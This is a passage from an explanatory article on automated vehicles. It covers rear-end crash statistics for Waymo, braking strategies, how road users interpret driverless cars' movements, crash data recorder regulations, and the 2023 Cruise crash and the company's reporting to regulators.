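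This check can't rule it out, because whether a car was stationary at impact doesn't show how abruptly it stopped. In the worked example, the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and has been stationary for about 0.4 seconds when the follower hits it, so it would count the same as a car waiting at a red light. A car hit while still braking would count as moving.

### Crashes per mile

Rates per mile avoid the problem because they count the two roles separately. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, could calculate them for Waymo because Waymo publishes its mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. They read the companies' reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported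 to the police.

| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the striking car | 0.04 (2 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| As the struck car | 0.26 (13 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

Dividing 2 by 13 gives a ratio of 0.15, which is close to Jang's figure, as expected when the studies use the same crash reports. The separate rates show that the ratio is low because Waymo's cars rarely ran into others, rather than because others ran into them more often. The best estimate is that others ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars, although the interval just includes no difference.

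Abrupt braking could still have caused some of the 13 crashes, since the rate might have been lower without it. Another IIHS result supports this possibility. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues counted 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes. The automated car was the striking vehicle in three of them, but they judged it to be the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in seven. It may therefore have been mainly to blame for at least four crashes in which it didn't hit the other vehicle. They don't list the reasons, but sudden braking is an obvious possible cause.

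Waymo's own published figures cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 73 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the 139 the company would expect from human drivers. They were in 28 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag went off, 42% fewer than the expected 48.

These reductions are smaller than Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes of all kinds and its 96% reduction in those between vehicles at junctions. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 16% of those expected from human drivers.

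Waymo's page doesn't separate crashes in which its car struck another vehicle from those in which its car was struck. If the IIHS's split of 13 struck to 2 striking applies, Waymo's car was struck in about 63 of the 73 crashes. Human-driven cars should be struck about as often as they strike, so they would be struck in about 70 of the expected 139. On that estimate, other vehicles run into Waymo's cars and injure someone about 10% less often than they do with human-driven cars. The split is based on 15 crashes, so the true difference could be larger or in the opposite direction. Nearly all of the improvement in front-to-rear crashes may therefore come from Waymo's cars not hitting the vehicle ahead, which their own software controls.

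The comparison has other weaknesses. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and drivers behind can stop more easily at those speeds. None of these figures covers Zoox or the other companies, which don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

Older evidence is mixed on whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) makes human-driven cars more likely to be struck from behind. Cicchino (2017), *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, compared US crash rates for cars with and without these systems. Cars with low-speed AEB were struck from behind at a 12% lower rate, but cars with both a collision warning and AEB were struck at a 20% higher rate. Cars with both systems also ran into the car ahead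 half as often, so the systems still prevented more crashes than they appeared to add. AEB has since become standard on most new cars in the United States, so more of the cars behind can now brake automatically.

### Braking only as hard as needed

An automated car can detect traffic behind as well as ahead, so it could brake more gently when someone is following closely. How gently it can brake depends on how much room it has in front.

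In the opening scene, the car is travelling at 50 km/h with the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If another car is following 18 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver again reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², the follower will travel 34.6 metres before stopping, however hard the leader brakes. The leader must therefore travel at least 16.6 metres before stopping to avoid being hit, and less than 20 to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Ignoring delays in the leader's own brakes, a steady deceleration between 4.8 and 5.8 m/s² avoids both collisions. Full braking at 8 m/s² stops the leader well short of the pedestrian, but the follower hits it at about 29 km/h.

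Each extra metre the lead car takes to stop, to give the driver behind more room, leaves one metre less between it and the pedestrian. Suppose the lead car aims to stop in exactly 20 metres and the pedestrian turns out to be 2 metres closer. If the car doesn't correct in time, it hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. If the following car is less than 14.6 metres behind, no way of braking prevents both a collision with the pedestrian and a collision from behind.

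Patel, Härri and Bonnet, in *Braking Strategy for an Autonomous Vehicle in a Mixed Traffic Scenario*, simulated a version of this idea. Their automated car increases its braking steadily from zero to the maximum and then holds it there until it stops. If the build-up is too quick, the human driver hits the car from behind. If it is too slow, the car hits the obstacle. At 50 km/h, with a human driver only 5 metres behind, they found these limits:

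| Distance to the obstacle | Build-up times that avoid both collisions |
|---|---|
| 20 m | None |
| 30 m | 2.1 s only |
| 35 m | 2.1 to 2.9 s |
| 40 m | 2.1 to 3.9 s |

At 96 km/h with the same 5-metre gap, the car needed to learn of the obstacle from 95.9 metres away and build up its braking over 2.4 to 2.8 seconds. Immediate full braking would have stopped it in about 60 metres, so the gradual build-up added about 35 metres. On a dirty road that limited braking to 4 m/s², the car couldn't avoid both collisions from that distance. In these simulations the car learned of the obstacle by radio before its own sensors could detect it, but it would get no such warning of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

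Patel and colleagues also assume that the human driver applies full braking 1.3 seconds after the leader starts to brake, however gently it starts. In the surprise-based model, the response time depends on how hard the leader brakes. If the leader in the earlier example brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 8, the average response time rises from about 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, because the car ahead grows more slowly in the driver's view. This slower response cancels part of the extra time that gentler braking gives the driver behind.

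The approach makes sense when the car has road to spare. A car that always brakes fully in an emergency leaves some of that road unused, when it could have given the driver behind more room to stop. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has less freedom to brake gently, because United Nations rules require it to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². When there isn't enough road to protect both the pedestrian and the people in the car behind, the pedestrian has the stronger claim, because the people behind have seat belts and a crumple zone, and their driver chose the gap. A motorcyclist following the car also chose the gap but doesn't have those protections.

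## How pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers read the car's movements

A driver behind mainly needs to know how hard the car ahead might brake. A pedestrian at the kerb or a driver waiting at a junction has to work out what an approaching car will do, largely by watching how it moves.

### Movement as communication

When two drivers meet on a street narrowed by parked cars, one may slow down early and pull towards the kerb, and the other may take this as an offer and drive through. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, uses video to study exchanges like this. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), he lists five elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine them to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences.

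When a car's movement is unclear, people can use other signals. *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle* describes video fieldwork in which drivers negotiated through their windscreens with gestures, nods and lip-reading. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to exchange these signals, so people have to rely more on its movement.

Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from inside self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one encounter. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, away from any crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family then starts to cross, the car moves off too.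 Someone in the back seat shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!" as the family jumps back onto the pavement.

When the car slowed, it looked like an offer to let the family cross. The adults declined with a wave, but the car stopped anyway, so the offer still seemed open, and after 11 seconds they accepted it. The software probably hadn't made an offer. The car may have stopped because people were close to its path and moved off because they had stood still for long enough, though the video isn't enough to confirm this.

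The footage shows how such a misunderstanding unfolds but not how often one happens, because enthusiasts are probably more likely to upload an awkward encounter than an uneventful drive. The software also dates from 2023 or earlier.

Brown found that the cars' most common response to an unusual situation was to stop, even when the problem was only a misplaced traffic cone. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes similar trouble at American four-way stops, where drivers have to agree on who arrived first. The self-driving car waits a long time, then sometimes sets off at the same moment as another car and stops again. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, points out there that human interaction has no "time-out mode". When a car stops because its software is uncertain, the people around it still have to guess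 what it will do next.

Some of this may already be out of date. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a Waymo car at a San Francisco four-way stop that accelerated together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn.

### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable movement from legible movement. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. This sense of "predictable" is narrower than the everyday one, because a pedestrian anticipating what a car will do next usually has to infer its goal first and then its path.

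Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the example of a robot reaching for one of two objects. People expect the hand to go straight to its target, but the start of a straight path could lead to either object. If the hand bends away from the wrong object, people can tell the goal almost at once, although they don't expect the detour.

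Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and the lower the cost, the more predictable the path:

predictability = e^(−cost)

For legibility, the model uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each goal seems to someone who has seen part of the path:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Suppose a pedestrian waiting to cross thinks an approaching car is equally likely to give way or carry on. The percentages for drivers in this table are invented:

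| What the pedestrian sees 40 m away | Drivers who will give way | Drivers who will carry on | Probability that this car will give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car still at full speed | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Car already much slower | 20% | 2% | 91% |

Drivers who mean to give way are more often still at full speed at this point than already much slower, so staying at full speed is more predictable. But it leaves the pedestrian thinking the car will probably carry on. Slowing early is less common but much more legible, meaning the pedestrian can more easily tell that the car will give way.

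To score a whole movement, researchers average the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on early moments. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the formula:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The function *f*(*t*) sets the weights. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for three successive seconds, the car scores 0.41 if the pedestrian's probability is 25%, 40% and 90%, and 0.94 if it is 91%, 95% and 99%.

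Dragan and Srinivasa found in user studies that a robot often had to move somewhat unpredictably to convey its intent, but that exaggerating its movements too much confused people and made them less confident about what it was doing. Their method therefore limits how far the robot may stray from the expected path.

Engineers have since trained neural networks to produce legible movement, as *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still uses the same distinction between legible and predictable movement. However, Dragan and Srinivasa tested their theory on a simulated point, a two-armed robot and a human actor, so applying it to cars goes beyond what they tested.

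### Why a correct emergency stop can be neither

How predictable a manoeuvre is depends on what the observer can see as well as on what the car does. When the car in the opening scene brakes for the pedestrian, the driver behind can't see the pedestrian and assumes the car's goal is to continue along the street. Driving on is the most efficient way to do that when the road looks empty, so a hard stop is about the least predictable thing the car could do. Someone on the opposite pavement who can see the pedestrian would expect the stop.

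An emergency stop isn't very legible, because observers need early cues to tell what a car is doing, and a sudden hazard leaves no time for them. Braking at 8 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h stops in 1.7 seconds. An observer can soon tell that it is stopping, but not why or what it will do next.

A car that stops suddenly for a pedestrian would move in the same way if its software had mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. Under Bayes' rule, seeing the stop therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two causes. An observer who has seen many needless stops will probably assume this one is needless too, even if it has just saved someone's life.

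Swerving gives people even fewer cues. The 2-metre sideways move calculated earlier takes about 0.9 seconds, not much longer than an average driver needs to respond to an obvious danger. It may also look like the start of an ordinary lane change.

A car can give earlier cues by slowing near a parked van before anyone appears. Koopman wants this kind of caution around schools, and it also shows people behind the car that the software is treating the place as risky. The car can't slow early for a hazard that nothing in the scene suggests.

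After an emergency stop, a pedestrian may mistake the stationary car for one that is letting them cross. If the software braked for a false alarm and then detects that the road is clear, the car may move off just as the pedestrian steps out.

### A cyclist following a car that brakes for nothing

Berge and colleagues demonstrated phantom braking in a cycling simulator at Delft University of Technology. The rider wore a virtual reality headset and pedalled a bicycle fixed to a trainer, so they could speed up and slow down but not steer. An automated car drove ahead, its centre 14 to 21 metres from the centre of the bicycle.

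The only participant was one of the researchers. She rode behind four simulated cars, passing 16 zebra crossings with each. A pedestrian stood still beside half of the crossings, about 1.5 metres from the road. The cars differed in how often they stopped:

| Simulated car | Stopped when a pedestrian was there | Stopped when nobody was there |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Conservative | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
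| Liberal | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Perfect | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The cyclist stopped all 28 times the car did, including for the 8 phantom stops. She began braking 1.0 to 1.6 seconds after the car. At her usual speed of nearly 30 km/h, she would have covered about 8 to 13 metres in that time.

The car failed to stop for a pedestrian at 12 crossings, and each time the cyclist rode on too. Berge and colleagues suggest that she may have become complacent, relying on the car's decisions instead of looking for pedestrians herself. Under their theory, a cyclist who repeatedly sees a car brake needlessly may instead lose trust in it, ignore its brake lights and perhaps overtake.

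The demonstration can't show which reaction is more common. The cyclist couldn't steer around the car, so she had little choice but to stop when it did. Her riding past the pedestrians is more informative, but the pedestrians never moved, whatever she did, and she may have understood the task differently from other people. She also knew what the experiment was about. Every car was automated, so the results can't show whether she would have copied a human driver as readily. Berge and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and recommend a larger study.

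### Lamps, displays and standard behaviour

Of the main proposals for making these cars easier to read, rapidly flashing brake lights are the most likely to help in an emergency, when there is only a second or two to react. Unlike steady lights, they can show the driver behind that the car is braking hard before the driver could tell from the shrinking gap.

The surprise-based model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. In the earlier example, with a gap of 18 metres and the car ahead braking at 8 m/s², it predicted an average response time of about 1.0 seconds. If the lights flash four times a second, a driver might need a quarter of a second to tell that they are flashing. If the flashing then removed all doubt, the driver would respond after about 0.75 seconds. That saves roughly a quarter of a second, in which a car at 54 km/h travels about 4 metres.

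This estimate is optimistic. Engström and colleagues didn't fit their model to flashing lights, and the calculation assumes the driver is watching and knows what flashing means. UN lighting rules already allow flashing during hard braking, but only above 50 km/h, which excludes much city driving. Flashing also shows only how hard the car is braking, so a phantom stop would trigger it just as a real emergency would.

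Marker lamps, usually turquoise, show that a car is driving itself. They can't help once an emergency has begun, because they are already on and don't change when the car brakes. They could only help earlier, if drivers who noticed them left a larger gap or expected more cautious behaviour. Drivers would need to know how automated cars brake, which may differ between companies. Some people might also take advantage of a cautious car by cutting in front of it. Researchers could directly test whether the lamps affect following distance by comparing the gaps drivers leave behind the same car with its lamps on and off. The lamps may add little on robotaxis, which many people already recognise by their sensors.

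External displays use text, symbols or patterns of light to show what a car has detected or is about to do. They suit slow encounters where people have time to look. *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used field tests to investigate whether pedestrians stop unnecessarily when a driverless vehicle doesn't show that it has detected them. A display might have helped the family at the kerb, but only if the car had then kept still. If the car had been about to move off, a message such as "Waiting for you" would have made things worse.

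In an emergency, an external display probably comes too late. A driver following at 50 km/h covers 14 metres during each second spent reading it, and can't see a display on the front of the car. The software also has to select the right message while it is still interpreting the situation. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a display couldn't have shown that it had.

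Another approach is to make the driving itself more uniform. *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety* (Jin, 2025), a University of California policy brief, proposes a car-following model that could be the basis for standard behaviour profiles. It has seven parameters: a comfortable spacing, a minimum spacing in stationary traffic, a time gap, a reaction time, a speed limit, and limits on acceleration and deceleration. Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model requires enough distance for both cars to stop if the one ahead brakes. Jin calls this "projected braking" and argues that human drivers do something similar.

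Jin tested the model with mathematical analysis and computer simulation. The brief reports no experiment on whether people find such a car easier to predict. In the model, a car takes about 300 metres to stop from highway speed, compared with over 1,000 metres in some older models. Stopping from 108 km/h in 300 metres requires an average deceleration of only 1.5 m/s². This is a gentle, ordinary stop, and learning to expect it wouldn't prepare a driver for a stop at 8 m/s².

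A standard could still help before an emergency by making following distances and everyday braking more consistent. It could also set a maximum deceleration, so that drivers behind would know how hard the car might brake. But a limit low enough to protect someone following closely could stop the car from braking hard enough to avoid a pedestrian. A learned planner also doesn't work from seven numbers, so engineers would have to train it to match the profile or constrain it from outside.

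The draft United Nations rules for automated driving require that the car not disrupt traffic unreasonably. They don't prescribe a driving profile, so companies are free to make their cars drive quite differently from one another. A British proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would revise the guidance to make clear that cars may still join traffic from a slip road or wait to turn, even if others have to adjust their speed.

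### Learning a fleet's habits

People may not need special signals from self-driving cars if they can learn how the cars behave. Human drivers vary, and a pedestrian can't tell whether the next one is patient, distracted or in a hurry. What someone learns from one self-driving car should largely apply to others in a fleet running the same software, because their driving doesn't vary with mood. With enough exposure, people could find these cars easier to predict than human drivers.

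In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people predict a robot's movements better after seeing examples of them. According to *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023), they showed participants several examples of a robot moving, then tested how well the participants could predict its movements in familiar and new settings. Some of the movements imitated human ones, while others were deliberately counter-intuitive. Familiarity significantly improved predictions, but how useful it was depended on how natural the movement was. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that familiarity was promising but needed to be combined with better-designed movement.

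People who work near robots also seem to value consistency. *But where are you going?* combines five studies at a large warehouse and reports that workers were most concerned with how the mobile robots moved, including whether they moved consistently. This finding doesn't show how accurately workers learn to predict a robot's movements.

Observations on real roads are less encouraging. *Interact or counteract?* (2022) reports on automated shuttles in Oslo, which researchers filmed from May to October at five places along a 1.2-kilometre route. They found several kinds of potentially risky situation in which the shuttles didn't always follow the traffic rules. They saw no clear change during those months in how pedestrians and cyclists behaved around the shuttles. However, the researchers didn't test people's predictions, so some people may have learned to predict the shuttles' movements without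 visibly changing their behaviour.

Even the same software can behave in ways that look inconsistent. In tests by Liu and colleagues, differences of a few centimetres may have decided whether Autoware braked. Two such situations would look identical to a pedestrian, but the car would brake in only one of them.

Software updates can also make what people have learned about the cars out of date. Waymo told Bindley that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, was on a crosswalk when a Waymo car started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. This surprised him, and he guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. Human drivers' habits also change, but a company can change how its whole fleet drives within a short time. It could reduce the surprise by announcing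 changes that pedestrians will notice.

Exposure probably helps least with emergency manoeuvres, because they are rare. Someone who meets robotaxis every day may see hundreds of ordinary stops and no real emergency. If most of the sudden stops they see are needless, they may learn to take the next one less seriously, a loss of trust that Berge and colleagues' theory allows for.

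## What the car records and who can see it

A car's records may show why it braked hard, but the people who saw it brake usually don't control those records. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of basic data around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automated driving system (ADS) was active and what it did. The company that operates the car may also keep a log of sensor data and the software's intermediate results.

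| | EDR | DSSAD | Operator's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags | Times of key events; around a trigger, also the car's motion, sensor information and images | Can include raw sensor data, detected objects, planned paths and commands |
| Period | About 5 seconds before a crash and a moment after | About six months of events (lane-keeping rules); images for 7 seconds either side of a trigger (new rules) | The operator decides |
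| Trigger | A crash-like change in speed, or an airbag | Each listed event; for the detailed data, a trigger such as a collision | The operator decides |
| Access | The car's owner in the United States; public authorities in the EU | Depends on national law | The operator, unless a regulator or court demands the data |

### The event data recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) continually overwrites a short record of speed, braking and similar data, and saves it only when a crash or similar event happens. UN Regulation No. 160, which governs EDRs in cars and vans, sets one trigger at a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. That is an average of 14.8 m/s², far more than tyres can produce, so an emergency stop without a collision never reaches this threshold.

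Hitting a pedestrian may not meet the trigger threshold either. An 1,800 kg car that hits a 60 kg person loses about 3% of its speed, or 1 km/h at 30 km/h. The EDR will then save nothing unless something else triggers it, such as an airbag deploying or the bonnet popping up to protect the pedestrian.

The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also excludes the car's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time, which an investigator would want. If the car has no sensor for an item the regulation does list, the manufacturer doesn't have to add one.

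These exclusions protect privacy, and so do the rules on access. In the United States, a 2015 federal law gives ownership of the data to the car's owner or lessee, and others usually need consent or a court order to access it. EU law requires the data to be anonymous and lets national authorities use it for accident research and analysis.

A pending amendment would make the EDR more useful for emergency manoeuvres. The proposal adds automatic emergency braking (AEB) and rollovers to the events that trigger a recording, according to *UN R160* (2026), an entry on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. A car whose AEB stopped it for a shadow would then save a record even if nothing hit it. The recorder would also store what triggered the recording, the status of driver assistance and the time to collision. The transitional provisions run until 1 September 2033, so older recorders will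 be on the road for a long time.

The new trigger would still miss many phantom stops. NHTSA concluded that the unexpected braking in its Tesla investigation came from driver assistance, not AEB. Such braking wouldn't set off an AEB trigger. At a drafting group meeting in June 2026, governments and industry disagreed about how often the recorder should sample the data, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group left EDRs for automated cars to the experts who write the ADS rules.

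### Recording duties under the new UN rules

The United Nations lane-keeping rules already require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It makes a dated entry when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, detects a collision, or starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the rules equate to six months of use. A hard stop without a crash therefore leaves a record in these cars if the driving system treated it as an emergency manoeuvre. But the entry doesn't describe the scene, so it can't show whether there was a hazard.

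The UN forum adopted two sets of rules on 24 June 2026, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The data that cars record therefore matters more than it did under older vehicle rules.

The forum had endorsed guidance on the DSSAD a year earlier, while experts were working out how to bring it into the regulations. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* divides the data into two kinds:

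- **Time-stamped events.** These include switching an automated driving feature on or off, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and fallback responses, such as bringing the car to a safe stop.
- **Time-series data.** Around a trigger such as a collision, the DSSAD also stores a run of measurements, including the car's motion and information from its sensors.

Late in the drafting, an April 2026 correction listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) made it mandatory to record images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. A May proposal put the same interval into the Global Technical Regulation. The responsible expert group then adopted revised amendments to both texts for the June vote, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) lists data recording among the final changes.

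In the Tempe crash, Uber's software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. A seven-second recording would have covered everything from that moment, but an EDR that saves five seconds would have missed the first detection. Investigators can also compare images with the software's conclusions. If the system reported a pedestrian and the images show only a wet road, the braking was probably a false alarm.

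That comparison also requires the DSSAD to store what the software detected. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were still proposing changes on "detected objects" and data precision in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). A pure end-to-end network may have no list of objects to store.

### Emergency stops without a crash

A recorder that stores detailed data only after collisions would miss most of the manoeuvres that puzzle other road users. TRL, a British transport research company, says the challenge is to define a dataset that also covers near misses and emergency manoeuvres.

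In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an extra trigger based on time to collision, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The industry had submitted its own position paper on the idea days earlier. With this trigger, a car that stopped just short of a pedestrian would save the same detailed data as one that hit them. The published summaries of the adopted rules don't mention the trigger, and the guidance gives collisions as its example, so cars may not record near misses in detail.

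If the car's own software calculates the time to collision, a trigger based on that value would also miss any hazard that the software failed to detect. It would record a phantom stop for a shadow that the software took for an obstacle, but not a near miss with an undetected cyclist, which is arguably the more important event to record.

For lorries and buses, a change in speed is a poor sign of a crash. A 40-tonne lorry doing 80 km/h loses only about 3 km/h when it hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car. The separate EDR regulation for heavy vehicles uses other triggers: sudden deceleration, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of safety systems. Two industry associations, OICA for vehicle manufacturers and CLEPA for European suppliers, call all three unreliable signs of a crash in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). They add that sudden deceleration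 is too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle has to keep the data for several months. They prefer airbag activation or a new trigger alongside a detected collision.

The associations are right that a recorder meant for crashes shouldn't fill up with hard stops, and using airbag deployment as the trigger instead of sudden deceleration would give cleaner crash data. But sudden deceleration is the only trigger on that list that would reliably record an emergency stop without a collision, so removing it would leave almost no data on needless braking.

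CLEPA objects more generally to the volume of data, warning in *Shaping the standard* that excessive storage requirements could raise cloud costs, complicate vehicle design and slow compliance. One event needn't take much space. At 8 megabits per second, a common rate for compressed video, 14 seconds from one camera comes to 14 megabytes. The cost depends mostly on how many cameras the rule covers, how often the trigger fires and how long the data must be kept, so the dispute over volume is partly the same dispute over triggers.

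### Where the rules apply

The forum voted twice because two international agreements govern vehicle rules. CTV News reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour. Under that agreement, once one country approves a car, its manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The forum's officials expect the regulation to enter into force in January 2027 unless too many countries object.

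| Place | Standing of the rules |
|---|---|
| European Union | Applies the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 will offer a route to approval once in force. The EU also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. |
| United States | Not party to the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 has no effect on manufacturers until the country puts it into national rules. |
| China | Not party to the 1958 agreement. It is writing a national regulation based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. |

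The vote does not oblige the United States to adopt the regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the second agreement, from 1998, is expected to start the process of adopting a new global regulation in part or in full. A country that decides it can't do so only has to give written notice of the reason. These rules therefore don't require American robotaxis, which feature in most of the crashes described so far, to carry a DSSAD. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that China's representative described her country's plans during the negotiations.

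The duties may also change soon. In March 2027, the forum could adopt guidance on interpreting both sets of rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Japan has already proposed a second phase of data elements for the DSSAD.

### The operator's own log

A robotaxi operator can keep far more than any of these rules require. Its log may include camera and lidar data, every object the software detected, the paths it predicted and the commands it sent. Engineers need this material to find faults and train new versions of the software. Storing all of it from every trip would be expensive, so operators have to choose what to save and for how long.

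*J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering body SAE, defines a minimum set of data and a common format, because in a car without a driver the ADS could be the only source of information about a collision. But companies can ignore the standard, and a common format doesn't give outsiders access to the data.

Outsiders usually get the log only if the company releases it or if a regulator or court demands it. Even then, they may depend on the company to find the data. In the Benavides case, which concerned a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, the family obtained important data only after an outside specialist recovered it.

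### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to study the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Both firms' reports came out in January 2024.

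Exponent could follow the software's conclusions through the crash:

| Stage | What happened | What the software concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the impact | The other driver struck the woman and threw her into the Cruise car's lane | It correctly detected, classified and tracked both her and the other car |
| Impact | The front of the Cruise car hit her, and the car stopped | It classified the collision as a side impact |
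| After the impact | A wide-angle camera on the left side could see her feet and lower legs until the final stop | It briefly detected the legs, but didn't classify or track them or her |
| Pull-over | The car drove about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph (12.4 km/h), dragging her | It was trying to reach the kerb, and didn't register that it was already in the kerbside lane |

The first row comes from Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), and the details of the camera and the pull-over come from Carrier Management (2024). Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the car's maintenance.

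The most important error was classifying the collision as a side impact, because this led the car to pull over instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is sensible after a minor knock on the side, since a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is a terrible response when someone is under the car. The location error removed another chance to avoid the dragging, since the car would presumably have stayed still if it had correctly registered that it was already beside the kerb.

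According to Carrier Management, Exponent's report made clear that a human driver would have done better. A human driver would have known that they had just hit a person, and would have had good reason to check where that person was before moving. Cruise's software tracked the woman correctly until the impact but then failed to use that information. Similarly, in the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded Herzberg's tracking history each time it changed her classification, although the two faults were in different parts of the system.

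The other kinds of record would have given investigators much less information. An impact with a pedestrian might not have triggered the EDR at all. The time-stamped entries of a DSSAD could have accurately shown a collision followed by a fallback response, but they would have left out the woman. Images recorded under the new UN rules might have shown her. The 20-foot drag would have taken about 2 seconds at a steady 7.7 mph, or nearly 4 if the car was speeding up and slowing down throughout, so a recording that ended 7 seconds after the impact would have covered all of it only if the car had set off again within roughly 3 to 5 seconds.

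### What Cruise told regulators

On 3 October Cruise shared video of the crash with officials, including the San Francisco Mayor's Office and NHTSA. But in early communications with some regulators, the company wrote only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents described by Fortune (2024).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) claimed that the video Cruise played in the meetings showed only part of the accident and not the dragging, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Quinn Emanuel found Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. Quinn Emanuel also found that transmission problems prevented some officials from seeing that part or made it harder to see, and that Cruise's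 staff didn't point it out aloud.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us-versus-them" attitude, but concluded that the evidence so far didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators.

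In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that left out the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise had a detailed record of the crash from the start, but regulators depended on the company to show them the right few seconds and describe them honestly. A better recorder wouldn't have changed that unless regulators could read its data themselves.

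### Crash reports in the United States

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the ADS or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. This includes crashes where the system handed control back just before impact.

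| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | ADS |
|---|---|---|
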